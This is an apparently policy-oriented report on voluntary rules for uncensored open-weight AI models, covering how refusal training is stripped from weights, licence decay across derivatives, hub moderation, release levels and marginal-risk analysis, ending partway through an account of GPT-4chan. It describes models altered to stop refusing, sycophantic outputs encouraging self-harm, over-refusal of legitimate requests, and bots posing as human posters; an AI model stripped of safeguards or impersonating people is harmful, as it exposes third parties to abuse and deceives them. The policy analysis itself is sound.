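# Voluntary Guidelines for Uncensored AI Models: The Proposals and Their Track Record

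## What uncensored models are and where voluntary rules can act

An uncensored AI model answers requests that most commercial chatbots decline, such as requests for a fraud script or election disinformation. Either its developer left out the training that teaches a model to refuse, or someone later altered the model to stop it refusing. People use such models to write fiction, test computer security, process documents privately and, in some cases, commit crimes. Anyone can download most of them from public websites, and few laws deal with them directly. A patchwork of voluntary rules governs them instead: advice to developers, licence terms, the policies of the websites that host models, and public pledges.

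### Weights and refusals

A language model is a large file of numbers called weights. A model small enough for a laptop has a few billion of them. When a user types a question, software converts the text into numbers, runs those through the weights in a long series of multiplications, and turns the result back into words. During training, a computer adjusts the weights repeatedly until the model predicts text well. Everything the model has learned is stored in the weights, without a separate list of rules.

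Refusal training is a later round of the same process. People compare the model's replies, and the developer adjusts the weights to make the preferred replies more likely, including refusals of requests the developer considers harmful. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) describes two common forms. In one, the developer trains a separate scoring model on the human judgements, then uses its scores to steer the main model. In the other, the developer uses the judgements to adjust the weights directly. In both forms, the model learns to refuse, and that learned behaviour is stored in the same weights as its grammar. Many companies also use filters, which are separate programs that check what goes into the model and what comes out.

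The weights of a closed model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, stay on the developer's servers. Users send requests over the internet, and the developer can log or filter those requests and suspend accounts. Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model, so the developer loses these controls, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues explain in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). Someone who runs the model at home can leave the filters off, and the developer never sees their requests. They can also alter the weights to remove the model's refusals, which is cheap and common.

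The developer cannot take the file back either. Casper and colleagues compare two releases by OpenAI. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading from one website more than three million times a month. Technical safeguards have not solved this problem. An update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), which an international group of experts writes for governments, described risk mitigation for open-weight models as immature, and Casper and colleagues expect that safeguards inside the weights can at best make it laborious to alter a model for harmful purposes.

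The loss of control is also why many people want these models. In an earlier paper, *AI Goes Off the Grid* (2025), Sokhansanj lists hospitals that strip names from radiology reports without sending them to an outside company, and lawyers who fear that a cloud provider's logs could make a client lose legal privilege. Commercial models also refuse some legitimate requests, for example in education and political organising, because their developers made the restrictions too broad. A rule that made local use impossible would harm all of these users.

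### Three meanings of "uncensored"

"Uncensored" most often refers to a derivative that someone has made by changing another model's weights to remove its refusals. Sokhansanj tested 20 of these derivatives on unsafe prompts. On average, they complied with 80.0 per cent of the prompts, compared with 19.2 per cent for unmodified models.

The word also covers models whose developers gave them little or no refusal training. A developer may publish a model right after its first round of training for others to build on, or may decide not to teach it to refuse. A norm such as "do not strip safeguards" does not cover these models because nobody has removed anything from them, so a critic has to object to the original release instead.

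Some uncensored models are offered through hosted services with few filters. The user never holds the weights, but types into a website whose operator has chosen to allow nearly everything. Such services looked rare in October 2025, when Sokhansanj found a single uncensored model among 529 on OpenRouter, a company that resells access to language models. But one reseller is a narrow basis for a general claim, and by March 2026 at least one other company was selling several openly uncensored models at different prices. For rule-making, the important fact about a hosted service is that it has an operator who can read the logs, close an account or answer a letter from a regulator.

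Using an uncensored model differs from jailbreaking, which means tricking a model through the wording of a prompt. A jailbreak doesn't change the model's weights. It takes some skill and may stop working from one week to the next, and the operator of a closed model can patch the weakness. An uncensored model has no refusals to get around, and the person who made it can share it with others in that form.

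### One model's path from developer to user

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a survey of public repositories up to March 2026, describes a case that spans the whole supply chain. A European company released a mid-sized open-weight model. A second company, which sells online access to AI models, commissioned an independent producer to make a version that almost never refuses requests. Other people then compressed and converted that version to run on ordinary computers and posted 73 repackaged copies on Hugging Face, the largest model hub (a website that hosts models for download). On GitHub, where programmers share code, 77 projects connect to the altered model or to the second company's service. They include chatbots, coding assistants, security tools and at least one imitation of a chatbot for criminals.

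Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang (2024) mapped these roles in *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* after a workshop held by GitHub and Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies, academics and civil-society groups. They warn that steps can repeat or run in parallel. One company can also fill several roles, as the second company did when it ordered the alteration and then sold the result. Still, each role has its own voluntary instruments, and the consequences of ignoring them vary widely.

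The original developer has more ways to act than anyone else, but only until it releases the model. It can make a public pledge or follow release guidance such as Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2024), which spreads responsibility across everyone from the developer to the application builder. Breaking a pledge or ignoring guidance may bring criticism, but usually has no other consequence. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) found no commonly adopted industry standard for deciding when a developer should release an advanced model's weights, so critics have no agreed basis for judging that decision.

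A developer can also slow the release down. In a gated release, users must identify themselves, accept terms or wait for approval before they download the model. In a staged release, the developer widens access step by step. The Chinese company Z.AI staged its release of GLM-5.3 in 2026. Vetted security partners tested the model first, then Z.AI offered wider access through its own servers, and it released the weights only after the safety evaluations. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes this process, but Z.AI co-wrote the document, so it is weak evidence of how demanding the evaluations were. A person who refuses the terms of a gated release cannot download the file from that page, but this restriction lasts only until somebody else posts an ungated copy.

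The paperwork that travels with a release matters more in theory than in practice. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. They separate three documents that people tend to lump together:

- A model card describes the model and its limits. It informs, and binds nobody. Of the 500 models, 498 had one, though the safety part was often only a general warning.
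- An acceptable use policy lists forbidden uses. Only 106 models had one.
- A licence grants the legal right to use the model, and can attach conditions to that right. 425 models stated a licence.

Someone who breaks a use policy faces little legal risk. American courts have been sceptical of terms that a website merely links to, and the developer rarely learns of the breach. In addition, 61.4 per cent of the 500 models carried permissive open-source licences, which grant such broad rights that a separate list of forbidden uses can hardly limit them. A use-restricting licence, which lets anyone use a model except for listed harmful purposes, has a stronger legal basis because the prohibition is part of the grant. The developer could sue, but it would first have to find the offender and might then have to argue about whether copyright protects weights at all, since copyright requires a human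 author.

Anyone who modifies a model is supposed to pass on the developer's terms. Google's terms for its Gemma models, quoted in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), obliged anyone who distributed a derivative to give recipients a copy of the agreement, including its restrictions. But the agreement does not transfer automatically with the altered file. The modifier has to fill in a licence field and write a new model card, and many leave the restrictions out. *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) traced 133,812 descendants of 1,916 models with ethical-use restrictions. The share that still displayed a restriction halved every 1.31 steps of derivation. At that rate, about a fifth of the models three steps from the original would still display one. The study measured what appears on public pages, and a restriction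 may remain legally binding after its label disappears, but people can hardly obey a rule they cannot find. Some modifiers also break the norm unknowingly, because customising a model for an innocent purpose can accidentally weaken its refusals.

Repackagers, who convert existing models into smaller or more convenient files, are easy to overlook and may be the hardest people to reach. Most of them did not remove the refusals themselves. 10a Labs found that only 24 per cent of the producers of uncensored models also redistribute them. Each original uncensored model had 2.4 repackaged copies on average, and taking down the original leaves those copies in place, in other accounts and sometimes on other hubs. For one of the busiest repackagers, uncensored models were 6 per cent of a very large output. An appeal to conscience will have little effect on someone who runs a general conversion service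 and pays little attention to what passes through it. The inherited licence and the hub's policy are the rules that can apply to repackagers. They can also remove a login requirement without any hostile intent, since Sokhansanj notes that third-party copies do not necessarily ask for the login that the original host required.

The model hub is the first place where a voluntary rule can be enforced. In its *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3*, Hugging Face listed the steps it considers when users flag a model as high-risk: showing it less prominently, asking the owner to gate it or make it private, and disabling access. The hub's content policy is also part of its terms of service, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, an annotated record of those terms, so a breach can lead to the loss of the account. The hub can do all of this without a court, but only on its own servers.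 Srikumar and colleagues considered a stricter approach, reviewing every model before upload, and warned that it would fit poorly with programmers' frequent small revisions and could turn a neutral host into something like a publisher.

Application builders put a model inside a product, and they can add filters, a reporting button or their own terms to restore some of what earlier steps removed. They also inherit whatever licence terms survive, often very few. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, traced models into 140,000 software projects and found that 35.5 per cent of the moves from model to application dropped restrictive clauses by adopting a permissive licence. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) found that licences written specially for AI survived only 4.2 per cent of such moves, and it advises rights holders to back a licence with a contract or a gate.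 A builder who drops the terms risks a complaint to GitHub or, in principle, a lawsuit.

The user is the last link in the chain. A hosted service can close the account of a user who breaks its terms. But someone running a repackaged copy offline may never have seen any terms, and no one else in the chain can tell whether they comply. Ordinary criminal law, which is not voluntary, still applies to what users do with the output.

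### How voluntary is voluntary?

The word "voluntary" covers instruments with very different force. The weakest, such as release guidance, model card templates and open letters from researchers, are only recommendations or appeals. A pledge is slightly stronger because signatories have put their names to a text that others can compare with their conduct.

Licences and hub policies are private rules, voluntary only for the organisation that writes them. No statute requires Hugging Face to forbid a type of model that is legal, but once it does, uploaders have to comply or leave.

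Codes backed by law are among the strongest voluntary rules. The European Union published its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025 to help developers meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Developers can decline to sign the Code, but those duties still apply, and signing is one accepted way to show compliance. The Code can also apply beyond the original developer. According to Tse and colleagues, EU rules make a modifier a "provider" with its own duties if the modification significantly changes a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It is not obvious whether removing refusals counts as such a change, and Tse and colleagues consider responsibility for harmful modifications unsettled.

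Legal backing is also weaker for the kinds of models that are most often uncensored. Chae and colleagues point out that the AI Act exempts providers of many models under free and open-source licences from supplying documentation to downstream developers, unless the model poses systemic risk. The law presumes such risk when training takes more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. Modifiers favour models of three to eight billion parameters because those run on a good home computer, and developers train models of that size with far less computation than the threshold.

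### Four questions for every case

A rule can exist for years without changing anything. To judge one, it helps to ask whom it bound, whether they complied, what happened when they didn't, where the activity went afterwards, and what legitimate research the rule stopped or slowed.

A voluntary rule often binds fewer people than its wording suggests. A pledge binds only its signatories, and a hub's policy binds only people with accounts on that hub. Even a norm that every large developer follows may not cover people who independently modify or repackage models, because they never agreed to it.

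Anyone can check whether a developer published a model card or whether a derivative kept its licence label, but compliance is almost impossible to check when a rule covers what people do with a model offline. Download figures are a poor measure of use because Hugging Face counts downloads rather than people, so a rented computer that fetches the same file each morning adds to the total every day.

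Banning material from a site can cause displacement, in which the material and its users move to another site instead of disappearing. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) takes the pessimistic view that closing access to open-weight models, on its own, pushes the problem into places that are less visible and harder to govern. It compares the models to encryption software, which spread as easily copied files, rather than to centrifuges, which inspectors can find and count. That is a reasonable prior, but a historical analogy cannot show how many users follow a banned model to another site and how many give up. The harm a rule prevents also depends on marginal risk, meaning what the model added to the tools people already had.

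Lost research is the drawback of restrictions that rule-makers are least likely to record. Scientists may be unable to obtain a model, wait a long time for approval, or encounter over-refusal, when a model declines a legitimate request because it resembles a harmful one. Some safety research requires direct access to weights, so closing a model can hinder the people who would find its faults. Srikumar and colleagues add that restrictive licences may also do harm indirectly, by driving users towards less restricted models and so reducing investment in the safest ones. Chae and colleagues expect the opposite effect from well-drafted rules, which would make the boundaries clear to researchers and spare them legal doubt. Both predictions rest on reasoning about incentives, so actual cases are needed to show which is right.

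## The proposed guidelines and the ethical arguments behind them

Most published guidelines for releasing AI models are for the organisations that train them. They only briefly cover people who remove the refusals from somebody else's model, so anyone who wants rules for uncensored models has to assemble them from several sources.

### What Partnership on AI asks of open releases

Partnership on AI first published its deployment guidance in 2023, and after a public consultation it added advice for the people who adapt, host and build on models. The website version, *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, gives developers a list of practices based on the type of model and type of release they select. A music generator counts as a narrow model. Chatbots, image generators and voice-cloning tools fall into a broad middle category. Frontier models are those that clearly exceed the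 state of the art or can act directly in the world.

The expanded checklist for open release covers only the middle category. For frontier models, Partnership on AI wrote checklists for restricted release and closed deployment. It advises developers of the most novel systems to start with restricted access and consider open release later.

The open-release checklist groups its measures under prevention, detection and response, and assigns each to a responsible party. Before release, the developer should filter the training data, above all to find, remove and report child sexual abuse material. It should then test the model for misuse, with outside testers if possible. Partnership on AI suggests a higher standard for open models than for closed ones, because the developer can do little after release. Testers may even train the model to behave as badly as possible to see what it can do. The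 developer can also stage the release, attach a licence that forbids harmful uses, and document the model's intended uses and limits. Hosts should have a regular procedure for receiving and reviewing complaints.

After release, services that run models for their users should watch for abuse, while hubs that only offer downloads should act on reports and make models set up to do harm harder to find. Everyone from the developer to the application builder should offer a way to report incidents, and can pass anonymised cases to the AI Incident Database, a shared record of AI failures. Hosts and application builders should warn, suspend or bar anyone who breaks the rules.

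Partnership on AI admits the limits of almost every item. For example, hosts identify people by their logins, so penalties affect uploaders more than downloaders. In the only sentence that bears directly on removing refusals, Partnership on AI suggests that people who adapt models "could seek to preserve or augment the safeguards" that the developer built in. Every uncensored derivative departs from this advice, but it is worded only as an option.

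For narrow open models, the website's baseline, or minimum, practices include safety features that users cannot easily remove, where they suit the model. But according to the checklist for more capable models, research on these features is still at a fairly early stage.

### Six levels of access

A developer has more options than publishing a model or keeping it secret. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, arranged the releases of 2018 to 2022 on a scale of six levels:

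1. Fully closed: nobody outside the organisation can use the model, and outsiders may not know that it exists.
2. Staged: the developer widens access over time. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019.
3. Hosted: people use the model through the developer's website or app, as with the image generator Midjourney.
4. API access: other people's software sends requests to the developer's servers, where the developer can log and limit them.
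5. Downloadable: anyone, or anyone with approval, can copy the weights, but the developer withholds other parts, such as the training data.
6. Fully open: the developer publishes weights, data, code and documentation.

Each step towards openness lets outsiders examine a model more thoroughly but makes it harder for the developer to control misuse. The middle levels are less secure than they look. The developers of the image generator Stable Diffusion first released a hosted version, and somebody leaked the weights 12 days later. An approved researcher can also pass a gated model to an unapproved colleague. Solaiman still considers gating a useful obstacle.

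The scale describes the release options but doesn't determine which one is appropriate for a given model. Stanford researchers called for shared release norms in 2022, but a year later Solaiman still found no body with the standing to define responsible release.

Tse and colleagues turned the scale into a decision rule in 2026. A green-zone model can be released with open weights if the risk is broadly acceptable for both the model itself and the uncensored versions that others may make from it. A yellow-zone model needs gated access, a staged release or a hosted service. A red-zone model cannot be released until it passes a new evaluation. Developers therefore have to assess uncensored versions before anyone has made them. Tse and colleagues argue for this because once a single capable team has altered the original and shared the result, ordinary users need no skill to obtain an uncensored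 model.

Their framework is strict only near the frontier. For models well below it, including most of the small models that people uncensor, they recommend simple evaluations and community self-governance. Developers assign a model to a zone by weighing its abilities, its likely users, the setting and society's capacity to absorb harm. The zones have no numerical boundaries, so two careful developers could place the same model in different zones. *Beyond the Binary* similarly proposes tiers of openness that depend on demonstrated safety.

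### Rules for models that run at home

*Local AI Governance* (Sokhansanj, 2025) is a peer-reviewed version of the earlier paper. It assumes that people will run models on their own computers whatever regulators prefer, and looks for measures that could still influence these users.

One proposed guideline concerns content provenance, a record of where a text or image came from. Users can remove compulsory labels, and the labels also endanger people who need anonymity for political work. Sokhansanj would rather have developers, journalists and researchers write their own labelling standards and enforce them through reputation and moderation.

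Another proposal is the "ethical runtime environment", an optional layer of software around a model in which the user sets the limits. A therapist might block replies that could harm vulnerable patients, and a researcher who works on dangerous topics might keep a log. The layer could also check the model file for tampering. This would protect users from accidents and sabotaged models, but it would not protect people the user intends to harm, because the user can switch it off.

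For institutions, Sokhansanj borrows the idea of polycentric governance from Elinor Ostrom, who applied it to climate change. Regulators, standards bodies, model hubs, professional associations and unions would each make rules for their own area and copy what works elsewhere. Developer communities would watch public code repositories for dangerous projects. People affected by AI would help write the rules, as Canada drew on public comments to design the impact assessment that federal agencies complete before using an automated system. Coordination would be slow and enforcement uneven, and a malicious user could always choose the most permissive venue.

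The last proposal is a liability safe harbour, which would protect people from lawsuits over harm they could not reasonably have foreseen if they had taken specified precautions. Ohio already has one for data breaches, under which an organisation with reasonable security controls can avoid liability. Critics say such laws mostly give powerful companies immunity.

The safe harbour is the only one of these proposals that offers a selfish reason to comply, but it fits uncensored models badly. Its suggested conditions for developers include protection against prompts that get around a model's safety training, which a model without refusals could hardly provide. Immunity also does little for an anonymous uploader, who is unlikely to be sued. It might appeal more to a company that sells access to such a model, if lawmakers replaced that condition with others, such as logging and age checks.

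### A checklist for uncensored models

These proposals combine into six guidelines for anyone who publishes an uncensored model. In the last column, "added" marks anything that isn't in any of the proposals.

| Item | What the publisher does | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling | Says in the model's name and model card that its refusals are gone, names the original model and repeats any inherited restrictions | Documentation: Partnership on AI. A model card designed for repeated modification and re-release: Chae and colleagues. Added: the warning in the name |
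| Test results | Reports how often the model complies with harmful requests and how capable it is in dangerous fields, beside the original and similar public models | Worst-case tests and comparison with existing tools: Tse and colleagues. Added: the same duty for people who only alter models |
| Gating by capability | Publishes weak models openly, gates or hosts stronger ones, and withholds the most dangerous | Levels of access: Solaiman. Zones: Tse and colleagues |
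| Absolute limits | Never publishes a model made for sexual images of children or of real people without their consent, or one that crosses a red line for weapons or cyberattacks | Red lines: Tse and colleagues. Added: the limits on image models, with no exception for any stated purpose |
| Stated purpose | Says what the model is for and why that purpose requires removing the refusals | Intended uses: Partnership on AI. Added: the reason for removing refusals |
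| Incident reporting | Gives a contact address, passes serious cases to the hub and warns known repackagers when withdrawing a model | Reporting channels: Partnership on AI. Added: the warning to repackagers |

Users can follow the same guidelines by reading the label, respecting the limits, using the model only for a purpose they would be willing to state, and reporting harm.

A frank label also helps people with bad intentions find the model, and a high compliance score may serve as an advertisement. Omitting labels and test results would probably be worse, because a programmer who builds a homework helper on an unlabelled derivative has no warning of what it will say to children.

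Gating can be light. The open model described in *Apertus 1.5* (2026) has a permissive licence, but users who download it from Hugging Face must first agree to an acceptable use policy, and the site records their agreement. Nobody checks whether users intend to follow the policy, but everyone who downloads the model from that page has had the chance to read it.

### The case for openness

The checklist assumes that some uncensored models should exist. The simplest argument for them is autonomy, the principle that adults may decide what a tool on their own computer will discuss and that a distant company has no right to decide for them. Sokhansanj's runtime environments follow the same principle by letting the user set every limit. But autonomy only justifies risks that people take for themselves, and most objections to uncensored models concern their use against other people.

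Privacy is a better argument for running models locally than for making them uncensored. A hospital that runs a model locally keeps its records in the building whether or not the model refuses some requests. The privacy argument for uncensored models is stronger when the confidential material is disturbing. An ordinary local model may refuse to summarise evidence from an abuse case, and the lawyer handling it cannot send it to an outside service instead.

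A model's refusals also reflect somebody's values. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argue in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that the developer of a closed model alone decides what behaviour is acceptable, whereas open weights let others decide differently. Solaiman gives the example of Stable Diffusion's safety filter, which mainly blocked sexual images and let violent ones through, reflecting a judgement that sex was the greater danger. Filters on sensitive subjects can also block any mention of whole groups of people.

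However, pluralism is an argument for models with different limits, and an uncensored model mostly has fewer limits. A religious school would want a model to refuse more requests, while a sexual-health clinic would want it to refuse fewer. A model that agrees to nearly everything would not suit the school and would only partly suit the clinic.

A better argument is that outside scrutiny sometimes requires a model that does not refuse. Kapoor and colleagues mention a study that simulated online behavior, including abusive speech that most closed models would have suppressed. Supporters of restraint reply that developers can give vetted users a model with fewer refusals, but researchers then depend on the goodwill of the company they are examining. Solaiman notes that conflicts of interest have prevented critics inside companies from publishing their findings, and outsiders whose access can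 be revoked may find it almost as hard to publish.

Another argument for open weights is that they spread control of the technology. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that training Meta's Llama 2 models would have cost about $6 million in computing at early-2024 prices, which few organisations can afford. Open weights let other organisations build on the trained models. Kapoor and colleagues concede that this does little about the concentrated market for chips and computing, and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) lists the effect of open weights on competition as a major gap in the evidence. Harris (2023), in *How to Regulate Unsecured “Open-Source” AI*, argues that public computing facilities and competition law could spread power without giving everyone the weights. That may be true, but few public facilities on that scale exist, while open-weight models are already available.

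### The case for restraint

The people a model harms often never chose to use it. A woman whose neighbour makes a fake nude picture of her never accepted the model's licence, and the neighbour's promise to obey it does not help her. Supporters of openness answer that the law should punish the neighbour rather than restrict the tool, just as it punishes forgers and does not restrict pens. This works when the police can find the offender, but Kapoor and colleagues doubt that new laws against such images will be effective, because people can share the images through anonymous or encrypted channels.

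Release is also irreversible, while a developer who waits can still publish later. This favours waiting when the arguments on each side are otherwise close, but not indefinitely, because each month of delay deprives researchers and users of benefits they cannot recover.

Scale is also a concern. A company that hosts a model can limit how much each customer produces. Harris points out that people with their own hardware face no such limit and can send personalised abuse or propaganda to thousands of targets. Some people clearly want to do this. Of 1,643 applications on GitHub that use uncensored language models, 10a Labs classed 25 per cent as explicitly malicious. The best reply is that a message still has to get past email filters and social networks, which can block a scam whether a person or a model wrote it. They probably work better against bulk mail than against one convincing message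 to a pensioner.

### Measuring what a release adds

The force of all these arguments depends on how much a particular release changes. A recipe that anyone can find in a library does not become much more dangerous when a chatbot repeats it. Kapoor and colleagues built a method around this idea of marginal risk, adapting the way computer-security specialists analyse threats. It has six steps:

1. Name the threat. Say who would do what, by what means and with what resources. "Cybercrime" is too broad, but "a lone fraudster sends tailored emails to a company's staff" is precise enough to study.
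2. Describe how much of this harm already happens without open-weight models.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters, laws and police work.
4. Look for evidence that open-weight models add to the harm. The comparison can be with the world as it is, or with another form of release, such as a hosted version of the same model. Closed models also have safeguards that fail, so the analyst should not assume that the hosted version is safe.
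5. Ask how easily people could defend themselves against the added harm, including with the help of AI.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

The method produces different results for different harms. Kapoor and colleagues first applied it to software that searches automatically for security flaws. In February 2024, they judged the added risk to be low because attackers had used such tools for years, defenders used them too, and there was no evidence that criminals had succeeded with open-weight models. Models have since become far better at this work, and Kapoor and colleagues expected such findings to change as capabilities grew.

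Kapoor and colleagues then applied it to fake sexual images of real people. People had long made such images with photo-editing software, but an open-weight image model lets someone build a version that reproduces a specific person, and once that version is public, people without any skill can use it. Prominent image models ran on a phone or laptop, so nobody could stop them spreading. The added risk was considerable. They concluded that restricting the general models was not feasible, but that cracking down on the distribution of versions made for this purpose was feasible and justified.

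They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found that six of the studies were incomplete. Those six may still be right about the danger, but on their own they did not show that open-weight models had increased it.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot establish whether a model should be released, and that it does not cover the balance of benefits and risks, the downsides of withholding a model, or unforeseen dangers.

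### When "it already exists" fails as an excuse

Suppose a hobbyist has altered a small language model so that it no longer refuses requests, and wants to publish it on a hub that already hosts several uncensored models of the same size. The most plausible misuse is email fraud by individuals. Fraudsters already write such emails by hand or with the existing models, and filters and bank checks catch some of them. If the hobbyist's tests show that the new model writes no better than the others, there is no evidence of added harm, and the same defences apply. This assumes that the new model is no easier to install than the others and no better in any particular language.

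Under those assumptions, the excuse is mostly sound. The hobbyist adds little to the risk of fraud, and requiring complicated safeguards would waste effort. The checklist would still include a label, test results and a contact address, which take an afternoon to prepare.

The excuse that a similar model already exists fails if the new model is better in some way that matters. For example, a model of average quality in English may be the first uncensored one to write fluent Swahili, so Swahili speakers had no similar model before. Developers therefore have to test a model before they can use this excuse.

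The excuse that a model adds little marginal risk also fails when the harm falls on a particular person. A thousand likeness models of actresses may already exist, but the first one of a schoolteacher creates a risk she did not face before. The excuse therefore does not justify crossing the checklist's absolute limits.

Copies create a less obvious problem by keeping a model available. 10a Labs counted 3,471 original uncensored models on Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026, and three accounts produced 52 per cent of the 8,164 compressed copies. If each copy independently had an even chance of disappearing within a year, a model with one copy would have a 50 per cent chance of remaining available. A second copy would raise this to 75 per cent, while a tenth would add about 0.1 percentage points. The tenth publisher could truthfully say that their upload makes almost no difference,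 but only because nine other people have already uploaded copies.

Small improvements accumulate in the same way. If each of ten successive releases is 5 per cent more useful to a fraudster than the one before, the last is 63 per cent more useful than the model available at the start (1.05<sup>10</sup> ≈ 1.63). Each publisher compares its new model with the latest one and finds a negligible difference, so no single decision looks important. The *International AI Safety Report* compares this to a frog in slowly heating water. It proposes setting a tolerable level of risk first and measuring each release against that level as well as against existing models. Tse and colleagues likewise ask developers to review the cumulative trend periodically.

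OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss-120b show the difference between the two measures. Before releasing the model in August 2025, the company tested it on practical laboratory knowledge relevant to biological weapons. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's frontier closed model, and open-weight models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well. Measured against those models, the release added little. But the best models in the test, open and closed, were also within five points of the estimated score of a human expert. A developer who looked only at the first result could miss the second, which matters more when deciding whether this kind of model should be public at all.

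The hobbyist's small model is far below that level. However, each publisher in a long series can use the same excuse, and no single publisher has a reason to set the fixed level, so a hub or a community has to set it.

### Can voluntary rules work at all?

David Evan Harris, who worked on election integrity and responsible AI at Facebook and Meta from 2018 to 2023, told a United States Senate subcommittee that voluntary self-regulation "is a myth" (*Written Testimony of David Evan Harris*, 2024). He gave the example of Facebook, which decided in 2018 to show people fewer viral videos and more posts from friends. TikTok supplied the videos instead and took much of the audience, and Facebook and Instagram have been trying to win it back with short videos of their own. He believes that whenever one company behaves responsibly, a less responsible one takes its place. He added that technology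 companies call for regulation in public while their lobbyists change every "shall" in a bill to "may".

Harris's earlier article applies the argument to open weights. Meta published Llama 2 with a 27-page guide to responsible use. The makers of an uncensored derivative ignored the guide and put their version on Hugging Face, where anyone could download it. One of his students had it running on a laptop in 15 minutes. Harris therefore wants binding rules with no exemption for open-weight models. Developers would have to register models above a certain size, cost or capability, and report serious faults to a public authority. Courts could hold them liable for misuse they should have foreseen, and hubs would share that liability. He would also pause new open releases until safety features become about as expensive to remove as a similar model is to train. Nobody has achieved that, so the pause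 could last for years.

He concedes that the rules should depend on how dangerous a model is, and that developers should be free to release a model if they can show that nobody could use it for harm. He also values open-source work and has contributed to it for decades.

Some evidence supports his view. *Beyond the Binary* points out that one company can publish a model after minimal testing even if another company considers that kind of model too dangerous to release. Sokhansanj cites studies of AI workers at companies with stated ethical commitments, where managers still put product launches first. Biologists who build AI models signed a voluntary pledge to test them before release, but they did not settle which abilities should trigger a test, so the pledge is hard to break.

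But the companies in the Facebook example compete for the same users and advertisers. A hobbyist who gives a model away has no market share to lose by labelling it, and a hub that bans one type of model may lose few customers. Some users will go elsewhere, but a fiction writer with a passing interest is probably less likely to do so than a determined criminal.

Binding law would also struggle with the people whom voluntary guidelines fail to reach. Sokhansanj argues that the authorities could detect misuse of local models only by monitoring personal computers, which would be impractical and violate rights. Harris himself writes that licences mean nothing to scammers and hostile states that already operate outside the law, and a new statute would hardly deter them more. His proposals would work best on companies such as Meta and Hugging Face, which are easy to find and have something to lose.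 Voluntary rules also work best on those companies, so a law would put more pressure on them without reaching many new people.

Voluntary measures and regulation can be combined. Harris wants companies to continue their voluntary measures while governments write better rules. Sokhansanj describes a middle option called "voluntary hard law", in which an organisation is free to make a commitment but loses something valuable, such as access to a platform or legal protection, if it breaks that commitment. Harris's criticism applies almost fully to Partnership on AI's guidance, which has no such penalty, but less to a hub that can close an account.

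## GPT-4chan and the call for community norms in 2022

In early 2022, developers had no common practice for releasing foundation models, large models that others can adapt to many tasks. Meta and the research group EleutherAI published theirs openly. OpenAI let the public use its models only through its own servers, and Google described its largest models in papers but did not release them. That May, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues argued in *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms* that developers should stop making these decisions alone. They warned that one careless release could harm people everywhere, and that developers who did not share what they learned would each have to discover the same dangers.

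### A board to review access

The four co-authors, led by the Stanford computer scientist Percy Liang, proposed a review board for outside researchers who wanted to study a model. A developer would announce which models were available and which questions about them seemed most urgent. A researcher would then submit a two- or three-page proposal describing the study's aim, a plan for handling its risks, and the access it required, which might be just the ability to send the model questions or might include the weights.

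At least three board members, including one from the developer, would read each proposal. They could question the researcher and negotiate a different form of access before the board recommended approval, rejection or delay. The developer would make the final decision and could overrule the board, but other people would be able to see that it had.

Norms would emerge as decisions accumulated, much as case law does, rather than being written in advance. Each decision would concern a particular researcher, model and purpose. Liang and colleagues wanted the board's members to come from universities, companies and civil society. They thought the public would distrust a board dominated by developers, but that a board without any developers might achieve little.

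The plan covered only research access, not products for the public. It also relied on the developer controlling something researchers had to request. Seventeen days later, a YouTuber published a model he had built entirely from public parts.

### The bots on /pol/

Yannic Kilcher, a Swiss machine-learning researcher, explains AI papers on a popular YouTube channel. Over about three months, he further trained GPT-J, an open-weight language model from EleutherAI, on posts from the anonymous message board 4chan, and called the result GPT-4chan. The posts came from /pol/ ("politically incorrect"), a section where racist and antisemitic abuse is routine. Other researchers had already published the collection, which held 134.5 million posts spanning three and a half years, according to Mellor (2022) in the Fortune article *‘This breaches every principle of human research ethics’*.

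Yannic Kilcher did not have to remove any refusals to make GPT-4chan. A critic quoted in Vice's *AI Trained on 4Chan Becomes 'Hate Speech Machine'* (2022) pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-3 had guardrails against this kind of use, so Kilcher had to build on GPT-J.

Kilcher then connected the model to bots that posted on /pol/ as if they were people. Ten bots wrote about 30,000 posts over two 24-hour periods, roughly a tenth of all posts on the board in that time. Kilcher had routed the bots' traffic through the Seychelles, and users noticed that someone who seemed to live there was posting constantly. Some suspected a government agent or a team. Empty posts eventually exposed the bots. Users often post a picture without text, and the model had learned to leave the text out, but the bots could not attach pictures. After Kilcher switched them off, users went on accusing one another of being bots.

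### How Hugging Face closed the model

On 3 June 2022 Kilcher released a video about the project and put the model on Hugging Face, where visitors could download it or try it in their browsers. He did not release the bots' code. His model card warned that the output would probably be offensive and strongly recommended against using the model in the real world without strict limits. According to The Gradient (2022), an online AI magazine, a Hugging Face employee confirmed that Kilcher had contacted the company beforehand and said it should probably have asked him to wait, because its gating feature was not ready.

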